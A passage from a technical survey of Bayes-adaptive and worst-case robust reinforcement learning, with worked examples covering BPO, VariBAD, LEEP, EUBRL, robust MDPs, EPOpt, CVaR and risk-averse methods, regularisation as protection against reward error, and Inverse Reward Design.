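| Swimmer | 36.0 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 29.4 |
| Ant | 117.0 | 111.7 | 112.5 | 116.5 |

In Tiger, BPO comes close to the 19.0 that Lee and colleagues report for SARSOP, a specialised solver. The optimal rule above gives 19.4, which is within SARSOP's margin of error. EPOpt always listens, and its score of −19.9 is exactly the discounted total of a reward of −1 at each of 100 steps with γ = 0.95.

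UP-MLE's result is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues say that the agent opens a door too early, as soon as one side is more probable, because it cannot distinguish a belief of 0.51 from one of 0.97. But an agent that always opened a door after one sound would score about −73. The trained agent must usually have heard more than one sound before opening a door, perhaps because it chose at random between listening and opening.

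In LightDark, the agent knows where its goal is but is unsure of its own position. Its position readings are accurate near a light and become noisier with distance. After 15 steps, it receives a penalty of 5,000 times the square of its remaining distance from the goal. BPO first moves towards the light to locate itself, then goes to the goal, while UP-MLE and EPOpt head straight for the goal. Attributing the whole score to the final penalty gives upper limits on the typical final distance from the goal of 0.18 units for BPO, 0.39 for UP-MLE and 0.61 for EPOpt.

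HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Ant are simulated robots with body parts up to 20% longer or shorter than normal. For these robots, using the whole belief instead of the best single estimate makes little difference. In Ant, even the policy trained only on the average robot does about as well as BPO. Lee and colleagues point out that moving is enough to reveal these robots' dimensions. The belief usually settles on one of the 25 candidates within a few steps, after which the best single estimate contains almost all the information in the belief.

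A belief therefore matters most when the agent has to give something up to learn, as in Tiger and LightDark. If every action is equally informative, Lee and colleagues recommend using the single estimate instead because it takes less computation.

An important weakness of these comparisons is that Lee and colleagues trained several policies for each method from different random seeds and reported only the best one. The reported margins of error do not cover variation between training runs, so a method that usually fails can look good if it succeeds once. This probably doesn't matter in Tiger and LightDark, where the gaps between methods are large, but it could matter for the simulated robots, where the gaps are smaller. Lee and colleagues attribute BPO's slightly lower score in Swimmer largely to random seeds.

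The method finds only local optima, so an agent in Tiger that always listens could get stuck with that policy. Opening a door a little more often at random would lower its return. To improve, it has to learn to open a door only when its belief is strong.

### Starting from experts

That difficulty is worse in complicated tasks, where the agent has to learn both how to find out which environment it is in and how to solve it. Lee, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization*, separate the two. They first obtain an expert for each candidate environment, which is much easier because the expert can assume that it knows the latent parameters. They then combine the experts' recommendations, for example by weighting each one by the probability of its environment. Finally, they train a network to add a correction:

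action = combined recommendation + learned correction

The experts alone would fail in a problem like Tiger. Each assumes with certainty that it is in its own environment, so none recommends an action that gathers information. The correction has to supply these actions.

The paper proves that training steadily improves the combined policy until it reaches a local optimum, provided the policy-gradient method improves the policy at every update. Because the experts do not change during training, adding their recommendation to every correction is equivalent to changing the environment's transition rules. The correction network is therefore trained on an ordinary decision problem with the same rewards, and any improvement there is an equal improvement in the original problem. The version of PPO in the experiments only approximates a method that improves at every update, and in two of the tasks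 performance may have dropped below that of the experts early in training.

The six simulated tasks included driving past six pedestrians with unknown destinations and reaching for an object on a shelf with unreliable vision. The new method improved on the experts in all six. BPO and UP-MLE matched it only on the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, and only after much more training. In two mazes where the agent had to discover which of four or ten goals was active, BPO and UP-MLE learned nothing useful until the experimenters added a reward for changes in belief, and even then they only partly solved the task.

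The same bonus for information can also make an agent behave worse. In a task with four doors, each open with probability 0.5, the agent could check a door with a noisy sensor or by crashing into it. Crashing carried a larger penalty but revealed for certain whether the door was open. Without the bonus, the agent drove up to the wall, where its sensor was most accurate, checked once or twice and went through the nearest open door. With a large bonus, it crashed into doors more often because the bonus for what it learned exceeded the penalty for crashing. The value equation avoids this problem because it counts information only through its effect on later reward.

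### Learning the belief itself

A Bayes filter needs a list of the latent parameters and a simulator that predicts their effects. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) train a network to form a belief without either. They assume only that the agent can practise on many tasks from the distribution it will face later.

The encoder is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It reads the states, actions and rewards so far and produces a mean and a variance for each of a few numbers that describe the task. These numbers have no assigned meaning. A second network, the decoder, uses them to predict all the states and rewards of the episode, including those still to come, so the encoder has to capture what the past implies about places the agent has not yet visited. A penalty also discourages each new belief from moving further from the last one than the evidence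 requires. The policy uses the current state and the encoder's means and variances to choose actions, so the decoder is not needed after training.

One test used a 25-cell grid with a goal hidden anywhere except near the starting corner. The agent returned to the start after each 15-step episode. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the cells systematically and, from the second episode, does as well as an agent told where the goal is. *VariBAD* reaches that level in the third episode.

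A common shortcut called posterior sampling needs six. At the start of each episode or at intervals, it draws one environment at random from the belief and acts as if it were the real one. In the grid, the agent picks a cell that might hold the goal, walks straight there, and picks another if it was wrong. This avoids planning over beliefs, but the agent keeps crossing cells it has already searched.

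Zintgraf and colleagues also tested *VariBAD* on simulated robots, averaging over five seeds. It adapted within its first episode and performed nearly as well as a policy that was given the task. RL², an earlier method that also uses a recurrent network but has no decoder, adapted as quickly but did less well on one task. The other methods needed more episodes. However, two of the four tasks were very simple, since the robot only had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards.

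The learned belief is not guaranteed to match the one Bayes' rule would give. It also relies on the observed rewards being correct, because the encoder uses them as evidence about the task. If a faulty sensor reported a reward in the wrong grid cell, the agent would become confident that the goal was there.

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent learns to adapt by training on many related tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field from early methods such as RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large generalist system. They list uses in robotics, where agents learn new strategies from a few demonstrations or a little experience, and in preparing space missions, where researchers pre-train models that can adapt quickly to changing conditions. They observe that large general models increasingly adapt in ways that once required specially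 designed training. It is hard to judge how far this is true meta-learning, because the field often defines its performance measures only informally.

### Limited training as hidden information

The methods so far deal with parameters that the agent cannot see. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that the same problem arises when the agent can see everything but has trained on too few examples. In one example, a robot feeds otters in different zoos. It can find the otters by reading a map at the entrance, which is always correct, or by looking through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. But it may misread the maps of new zoos, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

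The map shows where the otters are, but the robot's limited training leaves it unsure how to read the map, so in a new zoo their location is effectively hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. At the start of each episode, one of the environments consistent with the training data becomes the real one, and the agent does not know which. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return after training, provided the real environment is drawn from the prior.

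They test the argument on an image-labelling game. The agent is shown a picture of clothing and guesses its label until it is right or has made 20 guesses, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. An agent that has learned the training pictures perfectly has no reason to change its answer, so on a new picture it either succeeds at once or repeats the same wrong guess 20 times.

Suppose that an agent gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected number of wrong guesses depends strongly on the policy:

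| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most probable label | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Guess at random with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
| Try the labels in order of probability | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 |

The last policy is Bayes-optimal, but it needs memory to track which labels the agent has already ruled out. The best policy without memory chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of the label's probability of being right.

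Adding the same amount of randomness to every action does not replace a belief about the environment. For example, suppose a maze has ten forks in a row, the exit lies at the end of either ten left turns or ten right turns, and a wrong turn leads back to the start. The best policy without a memory chooses at random at the first fork and then keeps turning the same way, so it finds the exit in half of its attempts. A policy that chose at random at every fork would succeed once in 1,024 attempts.

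Ghosh and colleagues turned the argument into a method called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. At each step, the combined policy gives every action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. An action that only one policy favours therefore stays possible. In tests on four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP did significantly better than PPO on new levels in three games and about as well in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO became worse than a random policy on new levels, while LEEP did not.

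LEEP only roughly approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. It uses four policies to represent the whole range of possible environments, and the agent does not update a belief while it plays. The agent can hedge between the possibilities, but unlike the best policy for the labelling game, it can't rule out a guess that turned out to be wrong.

### Bounds on regret

None of these neural-network methods limits how much reward the agent may lose in its actual environment. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, prove such a bound for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their agent keeps a belief about the transitions and rewards but does not plan how it will change. Instead, it repeatedly solves the average environment under its current belief, using a modified reward:

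guided reward = (1 − u) × estimated reward + u × uncertainty

Here u is the agent's uncertainty about a state and action, divided by the largest possible uncertainty. In the simplest version, u is 1/√n after n tries, so the estimated reward has half the weight after four tries and 90% after a hundred. Older methods add a bonus for uncertainty to the full estimated reward, so a poor early estimate can mislead the agent. In *EUBRL*, the estimate has little weight until the agent has some evidence for it.

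After T steps, the regret is at most of order

√(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A / (1 − γ)²,

leaving out logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Average regret per step therefore approaches zero. No algorithm can achieve a fundamentally better first term, and this term dominates once T exceeds S³A/(1 − γ). With five states, two actions and γ = 0.9, that takes 2,500 steps. Unlike Bayes-optimality, which concerns the average over the prior, the bound holds with high probability in any environment of that size. It does require a prior that evidence can easily correct, and Ma and Lee show that a confidently wrong prior can leave the agent with a bad action indefinitely.

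They compared methods on Chain, with a slip probability of 0.2 that the agent doesn't know, and on Loop, where the agent can go round either of two five-step loops that give rewards of 1 and 2 per lap. The scores are averages over 500 seeds of 1,000 steps each. The last row gives the expected score of an agent that knows the environment.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average environment, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
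| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| RMAX (assumes untried actions pay the maximum) | 3,090 | 394 |
| BEB (adds a bonus for uncertainty) | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Environment known | 3,664 | 400 |

The top row supports the warning that Duff and Barto quote. An agent that always took the worse loop would score 200, so an average of 233 suggests that the agent usually settles there and never learns that the other loop gives twice the reward. EUBRL misses about 5% of the available reward in Chain and about 1% in Loop. Its lead in Chain is small, since two other bonus methods scored 3,462 and 3,465, both within one standard error (16) of EUBRL's score.

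In larger test problems with rare rewards, EUBRL generally needed less experience than competing methods and succeeded more often. But these problems still had few enough states to list in a table. Ma and Lee leave open how to estimate uncertainty and plan efficiently when a neural network has to replace the table, as it would for a robot with a camera.

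## Average-case and worst-case protection against a wrong model

A Bayes-optimal policy can do badly in an environment that the prior allows. A worst-case robust policy has the highest return in the least favourable environment of a given set. The two policies can differ even in a tiny problem.

Suppose the house robot will work in one of three equally likely houses, with a wooden floor, a carpet or wet tiles. Policy A always drives fast, which works well unless the robot skids on the tiles. Policy B always drives slowly. Policy C first tests the robot's grip, which reduces its reward by 1, then drives fast if the grip is good and slowly if it isn't.

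| Policy | Wood | Carpet | Wet tiles | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast | 10 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| B: slow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: test first | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

C has the best average and B has the best worst case. The average depends on the prior. If wet tiles have probability p, the expected returns are 10 − 15p for A, 4 for B and 9 − 6p for C. A is therefore best when p is below 1/9, C when p is between 1/9 and 5/6, and B when p is above 5/6. The worst-case choice is B for every p, so a worst-case designer acts like a Bayesian who gives wet tiles a probability of at least 5/6.

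Worst-case return also differs from worst-case regret. If these are the only three policies, the best possible returns in the three houses are 10, 10 and 4. The largest regret is 9 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, so a designer minimizing worst-case regret would choose C.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model for worst-case planning is the robust Markov decision process. It replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a collection of possible ones. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, attached a set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions to each state and action. A journal published that work in 2005, the same year as a similar paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The Bellman equation becomes

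V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ].

The agent picks the best action, and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst distribution in the set. If an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0, the equation uses 0.7.

The set can come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) maximises the worst-case performance over a confidence region for the unknown parameters. If the region contains the true parameters with 95% confidence, the policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case with the same confidence.

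The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. The minimum then splits into many small problems, and repeated updates converge as they do for the ordinary Bellman equation. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, use a weaker version in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but may link its choices across actions within a state. They note that without rectangularity the problem can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

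### What rectangularity costs

An adversary that chooses separately for each state can build environments that the designer knows are impossible. Suppose a robot must cross two rooms to earn 10, and exactly one of them has a wet floor. The robot always gets across a dry room but gets across a wet one only half the time. Ignoring discounting, trying to cross is worth 5. A rectangular model lets the adversary make both rooms wet, which lowers the value to 2.5. If staying put is worth 4, the robust robot stays put, although crossing is better whichever room is wet.

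Rectangularity also makes information about the environment useless. If the grip test in the three-house example were free, C would return 10, 10 and 4, which is at least as much as B in every house. But a rectangular adversary can make the floor dry during the test and wet afterwards. The robot would pass the test, drive fast and get −5, so B still has the higher value under the robust equation.

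Some researchers have relaxed the assumption. Derman and colleagues cite work by Mannor and others on particular kinds of sets that link the errors in different states. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) keeps more of the designer's knowledge in another way, using nested sets that each have their own confidence level. The designer can then say that extreme parameters are possible but unlikely without specifying a full prior.

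### Training on the worst environments

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) maximises the average return over the worst fraction ε of environments, a measure called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). This is the ordinary average when ε = 1 and approaches the worst case as ε approaches zero.

In the three-house example, the worst half of the probability consists of the house with wet tiles and half the probability of one of the other houses. Over that half, A averages 0, B averages 4 and C averages 5. C is the best choice when ε is above 0.4, and B is the best choice when ε is below 0.4.

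In each training round, the program draws 240 simulated robots from the prior and runs the policy once on each. It then updates the policy using only the runs with the lowest returns, which is 24 runs when ε = 0.1. Starting with a small ε made training unstable because the policy had too few good runs to learn from. The first 100 of the 200 rounds therefore used every run.

The main test used a simulated one-legged hopper with uncertain torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. A return above about 2,500 means the hopper reached the end without falling. The percentiles show the spread of returns over a grid of different hoppers.

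| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely model only | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 |
| All models, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 |

Training on many models instead of one nearly doubled the mean. Concentrating on the worst tenth then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. The drop in the mean was small probably because one way of hopping works on most of these robots. In the three-house example, by contrast, B's reward on wood or carpet is less than half of A's.

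The procedure doesn't quite match its stated objective because it runs each simulated robot only once, so a low return may come from a bad model or from bad luck on a good one. EPOpt also keeps no belief, so it can't learn during an episode which robot it is controlling. A designer can, however, update the prior and retrain between episodes on the real robot. When Rajeswaran and colleagues tried this with a hopper far from their initial prior, they found a good policy in 11 episodes. They estimate that training from scratch would have taken more than 20,000.

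### Guaranteeing a percentile

Designers may prefer a promise of the form "with 90% confidence, the return will be at least y". The percentile criterion chooses the policy with the highest such y:

maximise y subject to P(return ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the return is the policy's expected return in an environment and the probability is over environments. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this criterion for models whose parameters come from limited data.

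In the three-house example, a designer who asks for 60% confidence gets policy A, which returns 10 in two houses out of three. At 90% confidence, the designer gets B. No confidence level selects C. The criterion doesn't depend on how bad the remaining cases are. At 60% confidence, it would select A even if A's return on wet tiles were −500. CVaR avoids this by averaging over the bad cases.

Finding the best policy under the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, so *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates the problem with a robust decision process. If a set contains the real environment with 90% probability, a policy's worst return over the set is a lower bound on its real return with at least 90% probability. This bound is usually too low, because many environments outside the set would also give a good return.

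### Risk aversion with a belief

A bad result can come from a bad environment or from bad luck in an ordinary one. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) give the example of an automated taxi whose route through the city centre is fastest on average. Occasionally the route is very slow because heavy traffic that the taxi could not know about in advance coincides with a run of red lights. EPOpt's objective averages over the traffic lights within each possible state of the traffic. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return, so their policy guards against both heavy traffic and bad luck with the lights.

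They also show that this protects against errors in both the prior and the transition probabilities. The CVaR at level α equals the lowest expected return an adversary can cause by changing them, provided that no complete course of events becomes more than 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.1, the limit is a factor of ten, so an adversary that makes heavy traffic four times as likely can then make a run of red lights up to 2.5 times as likely. In the three-house example with α = 0.5, the adversary can raise the probability of wet tiles from 1/3 to 2/3. Policy C then averages (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 9 = 5, the figure found above for the worst half.

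This budget makes the adversary much weaker than in a rectangular model, where it can choose the worst case separately in every state. The state includes both the remaining budget and the agent's belief, so the agent can still account for the value of testing the floor. Planning takes a lot of computation, however. Rigter and colleagues use a tree search that tries out moves for both the agent and the adversary, and report that it clearly outperformed other methods in two test domains.

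### A quantile that rises during learning

A further approach builds caution into each step of the Bellman equation and lets it fade as data accumulate. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, replace the average over the belief with a quantile:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × (α-quantile over the belief of Σ P(s′) V(s′)) ].

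Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 1 or to a state worth 0, and the agent has seen each outcome four times in eight tries. With a uniform prior, the agent's average estimate of the next state's value is 0.5, with a 10% quantile of 0.30 and a 90% quantile of 0.70. After 800 tries with the same even split, the 10% quantile is 0.48. Valuing actions by a low quantile therefore penalises those the agent knows little about, and using a high quantile gives them a bonus.

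Their first theorem gives the size of this effect for a fixed policy with plenty of data. In each state, the quantile shifts the estimated value of the next state by about

z σ / √n,

where n is the number of visits, σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, and z is the matching quantile of the normal distribution (−1.28 for 10%, 0 for 50% and +1.28 for 90%). Later steps add up these shifts, with discounting. Four times as much data halves the shift. The estimate also contains random error of the same order, which does not depend on the quantile, so a cautious estimate can still be too high. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for CVaR, with a mean below the true value.

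A second result connects the method with the percentile criterion. To guarantee a policy's value in every state with probability 1 − α, the agent can use the quantile

1 − (1 − α)^(1/S)

at each step, where S is the number of states. This works because the beliefs about different states are independent, so the probabilities of being right in each of them multiply. But it requires great caution. With 16 states, a 90% guarantee needs the 0.66% quantile at every step, and the resulting value is only a lower bound on the best percentile.

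A permanently low quantile would also stop the agent from exploring. Song and colleagues therefore start cautiously and raise the quantile over time, faster for actions that the agent has rarely tried:

quantile = max( 1 − δ × relative visits × ln(2k)/√k, floor ),

where k counts the policy updates, δ sets the strength of the caution, and the relative visits compare an action's count in a state with the average count. With δ = 1, an action with an average number of visits is at the floor by the fourth update, at 0.47 by the hundredth and at 0.90 by the ten-thousandth. An action with a tenth of the average is already at 0.95 by the hundredth. If δ is small enough, the regret, averaged over the prior, grows with the square root of time, at about the same rate as for posterior sampling.

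They tested the schedule on two kinds of problem, with 100 runs of each method. In RiverSwim, the agent moves along a chain of six or ten states, with a tiny reward at the start and a large one at the far end. An agent with a fixed quantile of 0.1 stayed near the start of the six-state chain. In the ten-state chain, agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 stayed near the start, and their regret grew steadily. A quantile of 0.5 is close to planning with the average environment, which fails for the same reason as in the coin example of the previous section. With the rising quantile, the agent reached the far end and had lower regret than posterior sampling in both chains.

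The other problem, a version of the FrozenLake grid, penalizes exploration. A shortcut drops the agent into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9, and getting out takes five steps on average. All the quantile methods had lower regret than posterior sampling, which sometimes sampled an environment where the shortcut looked safe. A fixed quantile of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3, so an agent can be too cautious even in a problem that rewards caution.

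### Reward errors and regularisation

The worst-case approach also applies to rewards. Many algorithms use regularisation, which adds a penalty on the policy to the objective. Derman and colleagues prove that such a penalty is equivalent to planning for the worst error in the reward.

Let the true reward in state s be r(s, a) + e(a), where the designer knows r but not the error e. Suppose the squares of the errors for the different actions add up to at most α². The error changes the policy's expected reward in state s by Σ π(a | s) e(a). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least −α‖π_s‖, where ‖π_s‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. The error e(a) = −α π(a | s)/‖π_s‖ attains this bound.

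The errors in different states are independent and do not affect the transitions, so the adversary can use the worst error everywhere at once. The worst-case value of a policy therefore satisfies

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] − α‖π_s‖.

This is the ordinary equation for the value of a policy, minus a penalty. The penalty is α if the policy always takes the same action and α/√n if it spreads its choices evenly over n actions. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9, and α = 0.5. Always taking the first action guarantees a value of 0.5. Taking it 57% of the time guarantees about 0.6, the most that any policy can. If α is 0.1 or less, the adversary can do so little damage that always taking the first action is best.

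The shape of the set of errors determines the penalty:

| Errors allowed in each state | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Each action's reward is off by at most α | α |
| The squared errors add up to at most α² | α‖π_s‖ |
| The absolute errors add up to at most α | α × the largest action probability |

In the first row, the penalty is the same for every policy, so it does not change which actions are best. Randomising helps only if the adversary must divide a limited total among the actions.

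### Which reward errors the usual penalties cover

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a popular method, rewards a policy for its entropy, −Σ π ln π, which is larger the more random the policy is. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show that this also maximises a worst-case reward. For a single decision, the true rewards r̃ may be any that satisfy

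ln Σ exp( r(a) − r̃(a) ) ≤ ε.

In one example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. With ε = ln 2, the average of exp(r − r̃) over the two actions can be at most 1, where r is the original reward and r̃ is the adversary's replacement. The adversary therefore has to raise one reward to lower the other. Always taking the first action guarantees an expected reward of 1.31. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 73% of the time and guarantees 1.62. The worst case for this policy is a reward of 1.62 for both actions.

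The set with ε = ln 2 does not include a fault that lowers one reward and leaves the other unchanged. A larger ε would include it, but would lower the guarantee by a fixed amount without changing the policy. The designer therefore gets the same behaviour whether they expect large or small errors, unless they also change the weight on entropy.

The KL penalty used for language models has a similar interpretation. In the set Derman and colleagues derive for it, an answer's true reward can fall below the observed one by at most β ln(new probability / old probability), where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose training makes an answer 100 times as likely. With β = 0.01, as in one of the experiments on noisy checkers, the penalty covers an error of up to 0.046 in that answer's score. A checker that accepts a wrong answer makes an error of 1, which would take a β of about 0.22 to cover.

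Regularisation also does not keep the house robot out of the shower. If α is the same in every state, equally random behaviour gets the same penalty in the shower as in the kitchen. The shower still has the higher observed reward, so the robot still prefers it. To change this, the designer would have to give the shower a larger α, which requires knowing where the sensor is unreliable.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse to the equivalence. For any set of possible rewards, some reward function makes maximum-entropy learning produce a worst-case robust policy. That reward function is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so the designer has to solve the robust problem before they can specify it.

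### Errors in the transitions

When the transition probabilities are also uncertain, Derman and colleagues obtain a second penalty, α_P γ‖V‖‖π_s‖, where α_P limits the error in the transitions and ‖V‖ is the norm of the vector of state values. They do not require the altered probabilities to sum to 1, which makes the result more cautious than necessary. Their convergence proof also requires a small α_P, below 0.022 for 25 states and γ = 0.9.

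The penalty greatly reduces computation time. On a grid of 25 squares, finding a robust policy took 118.6 seconds with a standard method, which solves a minimisation problem at every update, and 0.03 seconds with the penalty. Ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds. In a separate check on a fixed policy, the two robust methods gave the same values.

Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee is weaker for changed transitions than for changed rewards. It is a lower bound, and it requires training on a different reward, roughly the logarithm of the original one plus a bonus for states where the outcome is hard to predict. Their experiments suggest that ordinary maximum-entropy training also helps. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to put a peg into a hole, and the experimenters then looked for the most harmful way to move the hole. The standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded when the shift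 was small and failed when it was large. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole.

Their test of robustness to reward errors is less informative because it scored the policies on the quantity that maximum-entropy learning maximises. The worst reward in their set is r − ln π, whose average is the expected reward plus the entropy.

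### Prior or worst case?

Lee and colleagues object that worst-case methods become too conservative when the worst case is extreme. For example, a designer might add a very unlikely house with an open staircase to the set to be safe. If every policy does worst in that house, a worst-case method ranks the policies only by their results there. Lee and colleagues also object that these methods do badly when the agent has to gather information, as EPOpt did in the Tiger problem.

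A recent experiment shows how much an agent can gain by identifying its environment. In *BAPR*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) reversed some of a simulated robot's motors and changed which ones were reversed every 250 steps. Their agent inferred the current arrangement from the robot's movements and adjusted its commands accordingly. It identified the arrangement correctly 98.55% of the time and had an average return of 3,297, compared with 2,287 for a single policy trained without such inference. The conditions favoured this agent, because it knew the four possible arrangements in advance and used a separately trained estimator. The results also varied between training runs, and the agent outperformed the single policy in seven out of ten.

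The argument against the Bayesian approach is that it depends on the prior, as Dimitrakakis (2011) stresses in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*. In the three-house example, a designer who puts the probability of wet tiles at 5% will choose to drive fast. If the true figure is 40%, that policy averages 4, while testing first would have averaged 6.6. Engineers often have no good basis for choosing such a probability but do know the limits on friction or mass, and a worst-case method needs only those limits. Its guarantee also holds for each environment in the set, which matters if the robot will work in just one house and a skid could destroy the robot.

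A worst-case designer still has to decide which houses go into the set, and there is no guarantee for a house outside it. Within the set, the choice between average-case and worst-case protection matters most when gathering information greatly reduces the return. If a grip test reduces the return by c, policy C averages 8 − c over the three equally likely houses and is never more than c below the best return. When c is 1, policy C is a reasonable choice even for a designer who distrusts the prior. When c exceeds 3, driving fast without a test has the highest average return and driving slowly has the best worst case, so the designer has to decide how far to trust the estimate of how common wet tiles are.

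## Treating the written reward as evidence of the intended one

A designer can be as unsure about the right reward as about the environment. Bayesian methods can handle both kinds of uncertainty, because the latent parameters can determine the reward as well as the environment. The agent assigns probabilities to what its designers might want and treats the reward they wrote as evidence of what they intended.

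### One belief for both kinds of error

In the set-up of Lee and colleagues, a single belief over the latent parameters φ can cover both wet tiles and a mistaken reward. But their Bayes filter learns only from how the state changes. If two candidates predict the same movements and differ only in their rewards, the filter multiplies both probabilities by the same number at every step, so their relative odds never change. To learn about the intended reward, the agent needs another factor in its update:

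b′(φ) ∝ b(φ) × P(s′ | s, φ, a) × P(evidence | φ),

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The evidence might be a demonstration, a person's choice between two outcomes, or the written reward function itself.

Uncertainty about the reward changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent can learn more about the reward or is averse to risk. Suppose the house robot thinks there is a 10% chance that standing in the shower is worth 1 per step and a 90% chance that it is worth 0. If the robot never learns more, its expected return is the same as if it knew the shower was worth 0.1 per step, so a robot that maximises expected return acts the same way in both cases.

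### Inverse Reward Design

Designers usually check a reward by watching what it makes the agent do in a few training environments. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this into a likelihood. They assume that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour with a high true return in training:

P(written reward | true reward w) = exp(k × G_w) / Z(w)

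Here G_w is the return, measured by w, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The number k describes how reliable the designer is, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

Their main example is a robot that meets lava, which its designer never considered. As an illustration, suppose the designer writes −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass, and lava keeps a default value of 0. In training, the robot can reach its target across six squares of dirt or three of grass, so it takes the dirt route under the written reward. Suppose also that grass is really worth −3 or −1 and lava 0 or −20, that the designer could have written any of the four combinations, and that k = 1. If the true value of grass is −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −9. Two of the four possible written rewards lead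 the robot over dirt and two over grass, so the probability of the written reward is e⁻⁶ / (2e⁻⁶ + 2e⁻⁹) = 0.476.

| True value of grass | True value of lava | True return over dirt | True return over grass | Belief, from an equal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −6 | −9 | 0.476 |
| −3 | −20 | −6 | −9 | 0.476 |
| −1 | 0 | −6 | −3 | 0.024 |
| −1 | −20 | −6 | −3 | 0.024 |

The odds are now twenty to one in favour of −3 for grass. The odds on lava's value have not changed, because the map had no lava and its value could not have made any difference.

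The robot then has to cross a map by either a shortcut over two squares of dirt and two of lava or a detour over eight squares of dirt. The shortcut is worth −2 if lava is harmless and −42 if it is harmful, and the detour is worth −8. A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of rewards from the robot's belief and plan for the worst of them, so their robot takes the detour. A robot that maximised expected return would take the shortcut if it put the probability p that lava is harmful below 15%, since the shortcut's expected return, −2 − 40p, would then be above −8.

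They tested the method on grid maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The literal robot could head for these squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors registered as such. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 noisy numbers for each square, none of which stood for lava. The method still avoided lava well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to these numbers. It did worse when the designer had first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

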